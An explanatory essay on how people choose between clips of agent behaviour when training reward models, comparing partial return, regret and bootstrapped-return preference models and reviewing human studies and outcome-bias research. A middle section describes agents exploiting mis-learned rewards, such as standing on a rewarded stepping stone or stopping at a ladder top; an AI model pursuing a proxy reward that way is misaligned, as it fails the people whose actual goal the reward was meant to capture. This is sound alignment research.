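In everyday language, regret is a feeling. The economists David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built theories of choice around it in 1982. In their theories, a person choosing between two gambles anticipates how it would feel to learn that the other would have paid more. The wish to avoid this feeling can change which one they choose.

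Regret in the sense of Knox and colleagues measures how much worse a decision is than the best one available, judged by expected outcome. It involves no feeling, and the labeller didn't make the decisions in the clip. The regret people feel depends instead on how the rejected option would have turned out. If you turn down a lottery ticket and its number wins, you may regret it bitterly. But if the ticket was a bad bet, turning it down was the best decision and has zero regret in the model.

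In Loomes and Sugden's theory, the value of a gamble depends on the gamble it is compared with, so a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The regret model gives each segment a single score that doesn't depend on the segment it is compared with, so the majority preferences it predicts can't form such a cycle.

"Regret" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that in online learning, where an agent learns while it acts, regret usually means the total shortfall over many episodes. It measures how quickly the agent learns. Suppose an agent always starts 5 moves from the goal, takes 9 moves in its first episode and 7 in its second, and makes no mistakes after that. Its total regret is 4 + 2 = 6, however many more episodes it plays.

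In a deterministic task, the two definitions agree. The regret of a complete episode is V*(start) minus the return, because no reward follows the end, and the episode adds the same amount to the online total. If we cut the episode into non-overlapping clips, their regrets also add up to this amount. For example, the first episode above could consist of the segment from 5 to 7, with a regret of 4, followed by seven moves straight to the goal, with a regret of 0.

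## The case for adding the expected future to the summed reward

The regret model recovers the right reward function only if labellers have correct beliefs about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy think this is too much to ask in many applications, since one reason to build AI systems is to make decisions that people can't make well themselves. They propose that labellers score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the labeller's own estimate of the reward that will follow:

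bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(end)

This V is the value the labeller expects from the state in which the clip ends. It has no star because it need not be the value of optimal behaviour, and it may be badly wrong. In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" means using an estimate of later reward in place of the reward itself. The score goes into the logistic rule as before, and the two clips can have different lengths.

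The algorithm fits two functions, r and V, to the answers. It treats V as a separate unknown, so unlike a regret learner, it doesn't have to work out the best behaviour every time it revises the rewards. Afterwards it can discard V and train the agent on r alone.

### A labeller with the wrong map

In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, a labeller wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip the robot takes one step left, towards a dead end, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. The labeller may wrongly believe that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

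Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells with a treasure worth 20 in cell 7. Each move subtracts 1, and both clips start in cell 2. The table shows the scores for two labellers who each imagine the robot taking the shortest route on their own map.

| Labeller's belief | Score for one step left | Score for two steps right | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left edge is a dead end | −1 + 14 = 13 | −2 + 17 = 15 | Right, 88% |
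| The grid wraps round | −1 + 19 = 18 | −2 + 17 = 15 | Left, 95% |

The partial return model predicts that both labellers will choose left 73% of the time, because one step costs less than two.

Suppose an algorithm is given the true grid and built on the assumption that people judge by regret. The second labeller's answers imply that left is the best move. On the true grid, that is correct only if the left edge holds something valuable, so the algorithm infers a large reward there. The robot then keeps driving into the left wall, although the labeller only wanted the treasure.

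A bootstrapped learner can explain the same answers with a high V in cell 1. Its reward function can still assign -1 to each move and 20 to the treasure, so a robot with the true map will go right.

The argument against regret assumes that labellers judge a move by where they think it leads, even when the clip shows something else. Suppose a clip shows the robot try to move left from cell 1 and stay there. A labeller who believes in the wrap and judges only the decision gives this move a regret of 0. But a labeller who looks at where the robot ended up will see a wasted move, and may stop believing in the wrap. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to people who revise their beliefs as they watch.

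### Why expectations should stay out of the reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which an algorithm that mistakes expectation for reward, even slightly, ends up with very bad behaviour. Van Roy explains the example in his lecture notes.

Suppose an agent works in rounds of about 100 steps. Most steps earn nothing, but near the end of each round the agent crosses a stepping stone, which has a reward of -1, and then reaches a goal worth 20. Completing a round therefore earns 19. Now suppose the algorithm gives the stepping stone a reward of +1, because people like to see the agent reach it. The agent then earns 21 in learned reward for completing a round and about 100 for standing on the stone for the same number of steps. So it stands on the stone and loses 1 in true reward at every step.

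Van Roy sees the same failure in an agent trained on human comparisons of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the agent stopped at the top of the ladder. He attributes this to the partial return model, which cannot represent a labeller who likes the ladder only because it leads to the key.

### How choices can separate goals from beliefs

People's choices can be used to tell r and V apart because the score adds a step's reward every time the step appears in a clip, but adds V only once, for the state where the clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and only the rewards can explain a preference between them.

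Marklund and Van Roy build on this to prove their Alignment Theorem. One of its two axioms is that some reward function expresses how the person ranks whole futures. These futures never end, so their total rewards may be infinite. The person therefore prefers the future with the higher average reward per step or, if the averages are equal, the one with the greater total advantage.

Under the second axiom, the person has one fixed picture of how the agent will act and how the environment will respond, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future that follows from it in this picture. The picture can be wrong, but the person must believe that a clip has only a temporary effect, so that in the long run the agent will spend the same share of its time in each state wherever the clip ends.

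If both axioms hold, the theorem says two things:

- Some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the person's preferences between clips.
- In any pair that does so, r ranks whole futures as the person does.

The second claim protects the goal from mistaken beliefs. An algorithm might find a different pair from the one the person had in mind, but the rewards in the two pairs can differ only in scale and by a constant added to every step.

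The proof first compares one-step clips that end in the same state to find the steps with the highest and lowest rewards. To place another step between them, it compares a long clip that repeats this step with a long clip that mixes the best and worst steps. If the person is indifferent between the two clips when 30% of the steps in the mixture are the best one, the repeated step's reward lies 30% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Economists use lotteries in a similar way to measure how much people value things. Here, the share of each step in the mixture replaces the probability of winning.

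These comparisons are hard to arrange in practice. The proof allows clips of any length and any sequence of states, including sequences that no agent could produce, such as the same move east from the same cell ten times in a row. Marklund and Van Roy point out that short clips can be enough if choices follow the logistic rule, because the frequency of each choice then shows how far apart the scores are. But the result then depends on the logistic rule being right, which the theorem doesn't require.

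### Two simulated people with one goal

To test the idea with short clips, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. Both gave that corner a reward of 1 and every other cell 0, and both expected the robot to get closer to the corner with 90% probability at each step and otherwise stay put. One knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other thought the grid wrapped around and so placed a high value on the other corners.

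Each clip showed three states from a random walk. The simulated people chose between clips according to the bootstrapped return model, and the algorithm fitted a reward and a value for each cell. To make the problem harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed pairs that ended in the same state. They then rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with the true rewards.

The algorithm recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error per cell, down to 0.1. Guessing 0 for all 25 cells would give an error of 0.2. Knox and colleagues collected about 1,800 human comparisons in the van game, but they had to learn only six numbers rather than fifty.

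Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's value function by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in expectations then dominated the choices. Showing clips that all ended in the same state sped learning up, especially when the values were large. But partial return would work just as well on such pairs, so the bootstrapped model is useful only for pairs that end in different states.

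The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the simulated people followed the same formula as the learner. The algorithm also learned from each person separately. If labellers with different beliefs answered the same set of questions, a single V could not describe them all.

### What happens if the learner assumes the wrong model

Nobody knows in advance which model a labeller follows, so it matters how badly a learner fails when it is built on the wrong one. Marklund and Van Roy worked out whether each learner would recover suitable rewards from an unlimited number of choices. For the case where labellers judge by regret, they assumed the learner has an accurate description of how the environment works.

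| How people choose | Partial return learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner handles partial return because it can set V to 0 everywhere. When people judge by regret, it can also set V to 0 and use the optimal advantage as the reward, which leads to good behaviour if people's beliefs are correct. If their beliefs are mistaken, the mistakes end up in the reward, as they do for the other two learners.

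A task with two states, good and bad, shows how a regret learner can fail when people judge by partial return. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. In the good state, staying gives a small negative reward, say −0.1, and moving gives 0. In the bad state, either action gives −1. The agent should stay in the good state, because moving back and forth gives an average reward of −0.5 per step.

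If the clips are one step long, people who add up rewards will slightly prefer leaving the good state, which gives a reward of 0, to staying in it, which gives −0.1. A learning algorithm that assumes the regret model will infer from this preference that leaving is the better decision once the future is taken into account. An agent trained on that inference will leave the good state and be worse off on the next step.

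A partial return learner makes the opposite mistake when people do consider the future. Suppose action A earns 0 and action B earns 0.5 in the same state. One clip shows A and ends in a state that the labeller values at 1, and the other shows B and ends in a state valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the labeller will choose A 82% of the time. If the data contain enough pairs like this, the learner will assign A the higher reward. This can happen even if the labeller's estimates of the future are correct.

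The bootstrapped learner does better in the table, but the table shows only whether a learner succeeds with unlimited data. The simulation suggests that having to estimate an extra unknown for every state is a disadvantage when answers are scarce.

### The missing starting point

The bootstrapped return ignores where a segment starts. It therefore gives the same score to 5 → 3 and 1 → 3 on the straight road, although the first agent moves towards the goal and the second moves away from it. The model can even rank bad driving above good. If labellers know the road, it predicts that 98% will choose 1 → 3 over 9 → 7, because the agent that moved away from the goal still ends closer to it.

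Ignoring where a segment starts helps in other cases. For example, the bootstrapped model, like partial return, predicts that labellers will choose the van that bumps into a house before delivering over the van trapped by sheep.

Marklund and Van Roy offer no human data on this question, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the model to future work. The closest test is in an appendix by Knox and colleagues, who thought it plausible that people ignore the starting state. Their expected return model scores a clip by its partial return plus V*(end), which is the bootstrapped return of a labeller who expects optimal behaviour and has correct beliefs. The printed formula begins with a minus sign, apparently by mistake, since it would predict that people prefer the worse clip.

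Knox and colleagues divided their human comparisons into sets of various sizes and trained agents on each. With every division, the regret model did at least as well as the expected return model, both in how often the agents were near-optimal and how often they beat random driving. This is some evidence for keeping the start state in the model. But the result measures how well the agents drove, which depends on more than how closely each model fits people's choices. It is also weak evidence about labellers with mistaken beliefs, because everyone had practised on the map.

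Marklund and Van Roy mention that one could add a term for the starting state to their model, which would then also cover the start-and-end version of regret. But the extra freedom would make it harder to separate goals from beliefs. Suppose the algorithm adds 1 to the reward for every move towards the destination and subtracts 1 for every move away. It can cancel the effect on every clip's score by adjusting the start and end terms to match. The labeller's choices then can't show whether they value progress for its own sake or only the delivery. Both reward functions lead to the same route on the original map, but if someone moves the destination, the altered one will still reward the van for approaching the old location.

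### Constants and early endings

The bootstrapped model shares a weakness with partial return. When both clips have the same length, the answers can't be used to tell whether the learner has added a constant to every reward.

This is harmless in the endless tasks of the Alignment Theorem, because every future has the same number of steps. Where episodes can end early, it can still produce a van that never delivers. The regret and expected return models are less exposed to this problem because they calculate V* from the rewards, so a constant that makes longer routes more attractive changes V* and therefore the choices they predict.

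Knox and colleagues describe how to partly remedy the partial return model by setting the reward to 0 after an episode ends and including segments that end early. A bootstrapped learner could do the same if it also set V to 0 after the episode ends. But this assumes that people see no value in what happens after the episode, which may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other work.

### Other ways to allow for mistaken beliefs

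Gong and Zhang (2020) considered labellers who misunderstand the environment before Marklund and Van Roy did. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, they point out that earlier methods implicitly assume people have correct beliefs about what a robot can do. Their method infers the person's beliefs along with the reward, using ratings of the robot's behaviour. They assume that people rate behaviour by how far it departs from what they think is optimal, which is close to regret. In a study where the robot's appearance misled people, the method still recovered their preferences.

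So the regret model can still work when the labeller's beliefs are wrong. In the treasure grid, the algorithm infers the wrong reward because it assumes the labeller has the same map as it does. If it could also learn that the labeller believes the grid wraps around, it could explain the answers without putting a reward at the left edge.

The same approach has worked for demonstrations. In the simulations in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first learned how users thought their actions affected the environment, then used this to infer rewards from the users' misguided demonstrations. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the users understood the environment, failed to recover the rewards. A demonstration shows what someone tried to do, but not whether they liked the result. Comparisons may make the problem easier, as Marklund and Van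 Roy argue, because a clip shows the labeller an outcome as well as an action.

A mistaken belief does more harm when it changes behaviour more. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), simulated demonstrators underestimated how often chance would push them off course. The change in their behaviour predicted the error in the inferred reward better than the size of their mistake about the environment did. By that standard, a belief in the wrap should do most harm near the left edge, where it changes which way the robot should go.

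Recent evidence also suggests that this happens with real people. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, found that people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about the environment as well as their wishes, and that standard methods can wrongly infer a preference from a misconception.

### Predicting the agent on the screen

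A labeller may imagine something more specific than the best possible future, namely what this particular agent will do next. SP3O, the algorithm that Assmus and colleagues proposed in 2026, assumes this. It scores a clip of L steps by the discounted rewards of the first L − 1 steps plus an estimate of what the last action will lead to:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²r_(L−1) + γᴸ⁻¹Q̂(last state, last action)

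Q̂ is the expected return if the agent keeps acting as it has been trained to so far, plus a bounded error. Assmus and colleagues argue that people can learn to predict the agent's behaviour from the clips they watch. Like the bootstrapped return, the score has no term for the starting state.

SP3O uses repeated answers to estimate how far apart two clips' scores are, then adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, without learning a reward function. It therefore can't separate r from Q̂, so a labeller's misjudgement of the future affects training.

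Longer clips reduce the damage from the labeller's error, because the discount factor shrinks the estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, the error keeps 96% of its size in a five-step clip and 61% in a fifty-step clip. But the same amount of footage yields fewer long clips, which makes the estimates less reliable. In tests on a simulated cheetah, the best clip length rose as Assmus and colleagues increased the footage available for comparison.

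In the longest versions of three robot tasks, SP3O beat three rival methods with at least one of the clip lengths tested. However, a program made all the choices between clips, using the reward that the agent actually went on to collect as its estimate of the future. The results therefore don't show whether people can predict an agent's future from a short clip, or whether they try to.

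## Whether the start and end of a segment sway people's choices

The partial return model predicts no preference among the segments 5 → 3, 5 → 7 and 1 → 3 on the straight road. If the start or end of a segment matters to people, they should choose some of these segments more often than others. Knox and colleagues tested this with the van game.

### Teaching people what a delivery is worth

Knox and colleagues taught participants the dollar value of each event, such as $50 for a delivery, and told them to maximise the van's financial result. Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but a coin can at best cancel the cost of the road, so the van can't make money by driving in circles.

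The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. All were in the United States and had done at least 100 jobs on the site, with an approval rating of 99% or more. They received a flat $5, regardless of the van's earnings. They practised on maps that each introduced one or two rules, then drove two episodes on the ten-by-ten map. After comparing the clips, they answered questions about the rules.

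Knox and colleagues discarded the data of 58 of the 143 participants because they scored below 4.5 out of 7 on these questions. They removed another 35 under the rule against preferring a sheep collision. The remaining 50 had given 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs.

### Pairs on which the models disagree

To choose the pairs, Knox and colleagues listed every three-move segment on the map and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. For each pair, they calculated the difference in partial return and the difference in how much the state value changed. They then sampled pairs from selected combinations of these two differences, including many for which the partial return and regret models favour different segments.

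For example, suppose the van in clip 1 follows the best route over one brick cell and two plain ones. It earns −4, and its state value rises by 4. The van in clip 2 drives three plain cells the wrong way, earning −3 while its state value falls by 3. Clip 2's partial return is higher by 1, but clip 1's change in state value is higher by 7, so the regret model favours clip 1 by 6.

The first batch of pairs produced 1,437 of the answers. When Knox and colleagues used the partial return model to learn a reward function from these answers, the resulting van did worse than one that moved at random. They added a second batch to help that model. Some of the new pairs compare a clip that ends the episode with one that doesn't. Others show the same route twice, but one clip starts a move or two later, so it reaches the end sooner and finishes with empty steps. If the skipped move was a good move that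 cost $1, the two clips have equal regret, but the clip that starts later has a partial return 1 higher.

Knox and colleagues report 311 answers in the second batch, which leaves the total 64 short. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later describe a control group of 50 people with 375 second-batch pairs, which is exactly enough to close the gap. This group seems to be the same people Knox and colleagues studied, although its first-batch count is slightly different, at 1,418.

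### Holding the money constant

If people only add up rewards, the change in state value should have no effect on their choices once the difference in partial return is fixed. Knox and colleagues tested this on sets of pairs, with the same difference in partial return within each set. Only two sets had more than 30 answers and included both pairs in which regret favoured the first clip and pairs in which it favoured the second. The first clip earned $1 less than the second in one set and $2 less in the other.

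In both sets, the more a clip's state value rose relative to the other clip's, the more likely people were to choose it. The Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together, was at least 0.3. If the change in state value had no influence, the correlation would be about 0, and one this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

The correlation of 0.3 may understate the influence, because people could answer only "left", "right" or "same", so even a strong influence could not bring it close to 1. The significance level probably overstates the certainty, because the standard calculation treats every answer as independent, but each person gave about 36. Still, the result is hard to explain if people care only about the dollars earned during the clip.

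The correlation is weaker evidence that people measure regret. The test combines the start and end values into a single number, so people who looked only at where the van finished could also have produced the correlation. On this map, the state value rises mostly because the van gets closer to the destination, so someone who just liked to see it heading the right way would make many of the same choices without any idea of the best return available.

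### How well each model predicts an answer

Knox and colleagues then compared how well the models predicted all 1,812 answers. They gave each model the true rewards and fitted only a scale, which sets how strongly a one-dollar difference affects the choice. They fitted the scale to nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth for testing each time. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on the test answers.

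The last column gives a simple forecast that would have the same loss. For example, a forecaster who gave one clip in each pair a 69% chance of being preferred, and was right 69% of the time, would have a loss of about 0.62.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 74% |
| Separate weights for start, rewards and end | 0.548 | 76% |

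The regret model's advantage over partial return is small for any single answer but large over all 1,812. A difference of 0.047 per answer makes the whole set about 10³⁷ times as probable under the regret model as under partial return, if the answers are independent. They aren't fully independent, so the real figure is lower, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

Partial return removes only 11% of the loss from guessing, and regret only 17%. No model could remove all of it, because each answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 to the total whatever the prediction, and no single prediction can fit two people who disagree about the same pair.

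The model in the last row, which Knox and colleagues call logistic-linear, is a more realistic target. It has a separate weight for each part of the regret formula, so it can reproduce either of the other two models, but its loss is still 0.548. The regret model closes about two thirds of the gap in loss between partial return and logistic-linear.

Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance that the labeller answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They expected this to help, but every model's loss stayed the same to three decimal places. Perhaps the filtering had already removed the careless participants.

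### "Before" counts for about half as much as "after"

The logistic-linear model scores a clip as follows:

score = w₁ × V*(start) + w₂ × partial return + w₃ × V*(end)

The weights that best fitted the human answers were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. Dividing all three by 0.34 makes them easier to compare with those of the other models, including the expected return model, which leaves out the start value.

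| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to human answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the end value, which is what the van could still earn after the clip, almost the same weight as the rewards they saw it earn on screen. This is close to the equal weighting that the regret model assumes. For a given outcome, a better starting position made a clip look worse, as the model also assumes, but people gave the start value only about half the weight it has in the model.

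On the straight road, the regret model predicts the same preference for 5 → 3 over either 5 → 7 or 1 → 3. But with the fitted weights, people would choose 5 → 3 over 5 → 7, which ends in a worse place, 78% of the time, and over 1 → 3, which starts in a better place, only 67% of the time. Both figures are well below the 98% that the regret model gives when a dollar counts as one point of score, because real labellers were much less consistent.

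The low start weight also means that people judged more than the driving. The segments 5 → 3 and 15 → 13 both show faultless driving and have the same partial return, so the partial return and regret models both predict a 50% split. But the fitted weights predict that 80% of choices go to 5 → 3. People seem to have given the van some credit for being near its destination, even though it may have started there.

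A start weight of −0.53 is almost exactly halfway between regret and expected return. Knox and colleagues did not include expected return in their comparison of predictions, so we can't tell from the losses which of the two fits people better. The weight is also an average over 50 people. Everyone may have given the starting position half the weight that regret gives it, or about half of them may have ignored it while the rest gave it full weight. The average would be about the same in both cases, but they would call for different models.

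The same caution applies to the precise numbers. Knox and colleagues report the average weights over the ten rounds of fitting, without a margin of error. Only pairs of clips with different starting values help to estimate the start weight. The start and end values of a three-move clip also tend to be similar unless the episode ends, which makes their effects harder to separate. The evidence that the end of a clip affects people's choices is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much the start does.

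### Who the fifty people were

Knox and colleagues discarded the data from 93 of the 143 participants (65%). Removing people who preferred a collision probably helped both models, since hitting a sheep on this map has both a low partial return and a high regret. The questions about the rules are more of a concern, because two of the seven asked whether it is ever a good choice to hit a roadblock or to enter the brick area. The right answer to both is yes, since taking a small penalty can open up a better route. People who think ahead are more likely to see this and also more likely to judge a clip by where it leads.

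Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that a data management error destroyed the filtered-out data from the experiment with the control group of 50. If those were the 2022 participants, nobody can now check how the excluded people chose or whether the filtering favoured the regret model.

The practice sessions raise another doubt, because they may have taught this control group to think about missed opportunities in a way that ordinary labellers would not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they taught them the game as in the 2022 study. While practising with the van, everyone in the experiment saw four numbers on screen: the score, the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves so far, and the difference between the last two. This difference is the regret, which the researchers called the "opportunity cost". The control group no longer saw these numbers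 when comparing clips.

The argument also assumes that participants adopted the rewards they had learned. Someone might have liked progress towards the destination for its own sake, although the rules gave no money for it. A partial return model with the right private rewards could then explain that person's choices, even if they look like regret. The questionnaire suggests that some people did think of the goal in this way, since Knox and colleagues planned partial credit for an answer that combined "To maximize profit" with "To get to a specific location".

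### One map without chance

All the answers concern a single map, on which people could see the van's position and the destination at a glance. The start and end values might have much less influence in a task where it is harder to tell how good a position is. Knox and colleagues also included many pairs on which the models disagree. This made the models easier to tell apart, but the gap of 0.047 is specific to that mixture of pairs and could be larger or smaller for clips taken from an agent in training.

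Nothing in the van game happened by chance, so labellers would have given the same answers whether they judged by regret or by change in expected return. The data therefore can't show whether people judge how good the van's decisions were or how much its prospects improved.

### Later human data

No independent group appears to have repeated the study in 2025 or 2026. Assmus and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still cite the 2022 paper when they question whether partial return describes real preferences. The closest thing to a replication is by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one. They mainly wanted to change how people answer, but their later experiments included control groups that they did not try to influence.

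These groups help address the worry about the practice screens. Their members came from Prolific, a different recruitment service, and while practising they saw only the "score so far", which is the partial return. If the display had determined how people judged clips, these participants should have leaned towards partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the participants naturally tended to follow regret instead.

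The clearest comparison comes from the spaceship game, where the regret model predicted the choices of ten people trained in neither model better than the partial return model predicted the choices of ten people trained to use partial return. The game's rewards differed from the van game's, including −5 for an ordinary move and −15 for a move through an asteroid field, so the tendency isn't limited to the van game's dollar amounts. But both games used a small grid with a vehicle and a destination.

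These later experiments can't show whether the start of a segment affects people's choices, because both segments in a pair always began in the same state and V*(start) cancelled out. They do support the finding that people consider what could happen after a segment ends, but the evidence for the half-sized weight on the starting position still comes from the 2022 data.

There is less evidence from outside grid games. The human labels for Kim, Park and colleagues' robot ant can't show whether people consider its heading unprompted, because the instructions told labellers to do so. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list robotics among the areas that still need studies like theirs. They also note that most language model training compares single replies, which largely removes the difference between the preference models. For a comparable test, people would need to compare parts of a longer conversation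 that continues after each part ends.

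## Whether people judge the decision or the outcome

When chance affects an action's result, a good decision can turn out badly, or the reverse. A labeller sees both the decision and its result, and could judge the clip by either. Chance played no part in the van game, so the original delivery data can't show which one people use.

### Taking luck out of the score

In a deterministic task, the regret of one move is

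V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

where s′ is the state the move leads to. The bracket is what the move turned out to be worth. When chance plays a part, the same move from the same state can turn out to be worth more or less, so this formula would give it a different regret each time. A foolish move that happened to end well could then score better than a sensible one.

To prevent this, Knox and colleagues measure luck as the gap between what the move turned out to be worth and what it is worth on average:

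luck = [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a)

Luck is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. It averages zero, because Q* is the average value of the bracket. Adding luck to deterministic regret takes away the credit for good luck and the blame for bad luck. The bracket then cancels:

regret = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

This is the general formula for regret. It depends only on the state and the action, so an optimal move has zero regret however it turns out. Change in expected return leaves luck in. For a single move or a whole segment,

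change in expected return = luck − regret

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 100. Not buying is worth 0, and buying is worth −1 + 0.001 × 100 = −0.9 on average. The best decision is not to buy, so V* is 0 and buying has a regret of 0.9.

| What the clip shows | Regret | Luck | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone declines the ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
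| Someone buys it and loses | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Someone buys it and wins | 0.9 | +99.9 | +99 |

Regret measures the choice, so the regret model predicts that 71% of the time labellers will prefer the person who declines the ticket, whether the buyer wins or loses. It also predicts that labellers will split evenly between the winner and the loser. If labellers instead judge by change in expected return, which measures what happened, practically all of them will prefer the winner.

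Knox and colleagues criticise the partial return model because it can favour a bad decision with a lucky outcome, such as buying a winning ticket. Change in expected return can do the same. In this example it gives the same three scores as partial return, because nothing of value follows the draw.

Apart from their sign, the two measures differ only if the clip shows how the gamble turns out. If the clip ends after the purchase but before the draw, the ticket is still worth 0.1, and the change in expected return is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, which is the regret with its sign reversed. An experimenter who wants people to judge the decision could therefore end the clip before the chance event.

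Knox and colleagues assumed that labellers would judge the decision, but they weren't sure. They suspected that people can express either kind of preference, and that training or screen design could influence which. They also noted that the deterministic formula would suit people who judge by outcomes, even in a task with chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later made this a separate preference model, with change in expected return as the score.

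### Outcome bias

Psychologists have studied a closely related question since the 1980s. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

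The students had all the information that the doctor had, so the outcome was no evidence of how well he had reasoned. They still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good, by an average of 0.7 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The difference appeared even though the same students saw both versions and many said that they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

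Readers of the medical cases may suspect that the doctor knew more than the description mentions. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, in which 40 people judged simple money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one set of cases, a person chose between a sure $100 and a 50% chance of $200. The ratings run from −30 to 30. The last two columns show the preference models applied to the same choices, assuming that people value each dollar equally.

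| Choice | Result | Mean rating | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Wins $200 | 3.0 | 0 | +100 |
| Gamble | Wins nothing | −8.9 | 0 | −100 |
| Sure $100 | Gamble would have won | 12.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure $100 | Gamble would have lost | 18.1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither model fits these ratings. If people judged only the decision, the two gamblers should have received the same rating, but the winner scored about 12 points more than the loser. If people judged only the outcome, the winner should have come first, but both people who took the sure $100 scored higher. A dislike of risk could explain why the safe choice scored well, but not why the two gamblers, who made the same choice at the same odds, received different ratings.

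The people who took the sure $100 also got a higher rating when the gamble they turned down would have failed. Neither model has a term for what the rejected option would have paid. This effect is closer to the emotion in the theories of Bell and of Loomes and Sugden, which Baron and Hershey had in mind when they designed the experiment.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a much larger, preregistered study, repeated part of their small first experiment by showing 692 people the bypass case. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. When the doctor made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large.

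Most of these people thought the outcome should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, and only 44 said it definitely or probably shouldn't. Even those 44 rated the successful decision 0.75 points higher, although with so few people the size of that gap is uncertain. Aiyer and colleagues point out that they tested only one scenario. They also had no group that wasn't told the result, so they can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. But other researchers have found the bias in many settings, and Lewis and Simmons call it pervasive in *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020).

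### What outcome bias means for the regret model

These studies asked people to rate the thinking behind one decision, not to say which of two clips they prefer. This difference probably makes the findings a bigger problem for the regret model. If outcomes affect people's ratings even when the question is about the quality of thinking, they should have at least as much effect when the question is what people prefer, since it isn't a mistake to prefer winning.

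So the regret model's prediction of an even split between the winner and the loser is doubtful as a description of people. Change in expected return has the opposite problem, since it gives a bad decision full credit for good luck. A compromise would be to count only part of the luck:

score = k × luck − regret

With k = 0, this is the regret model, and with k = 1, it is the change in expected return model. The gamblers' ratings suggest a value in between, at least for judgements of thinking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared only the two extremes.

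Labellers can also have a good reason to take results into account. Baron and Hershey told people the odds because someone who doesn't know them can learn about them from the result. If a labeller doesn't know how slippery a road is, a skid is evidence that the car was going too fast. This labeller may be trying to judge the decision, as the regret model assumes, but their answer will still depend on the outcome. Few labellers outside an experiment know the exact odds, so results may influence real answers more than they influenced the gambling ratings.

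Some conditions seem to weaken outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite one study in which it was weaker among more senior people, and another in which it shrank when the researchers drew attention to the decision-makers' intentions. Using expert labellers, or telling labellers what the agent was trying to do, might therefore produce answers closer to those the regret model predicts.

### Showing people the numbers

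Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could change how people choose between clips. They randomly assigned people to groups, tried to steer some groups towards a particular preference model, and compared them with control groups. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they also tried to steer people towards preferences based on change in expected return, and included a game involving chance.

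The table shows how many answers each model predicted correctly when it always picked the clip with the better score. The last column shows whether the difference from the control group was statistically significant. The researchers also compared the groups by the probability each model assigned to their answers, and reached the same conclusion in every row.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Significant |
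|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
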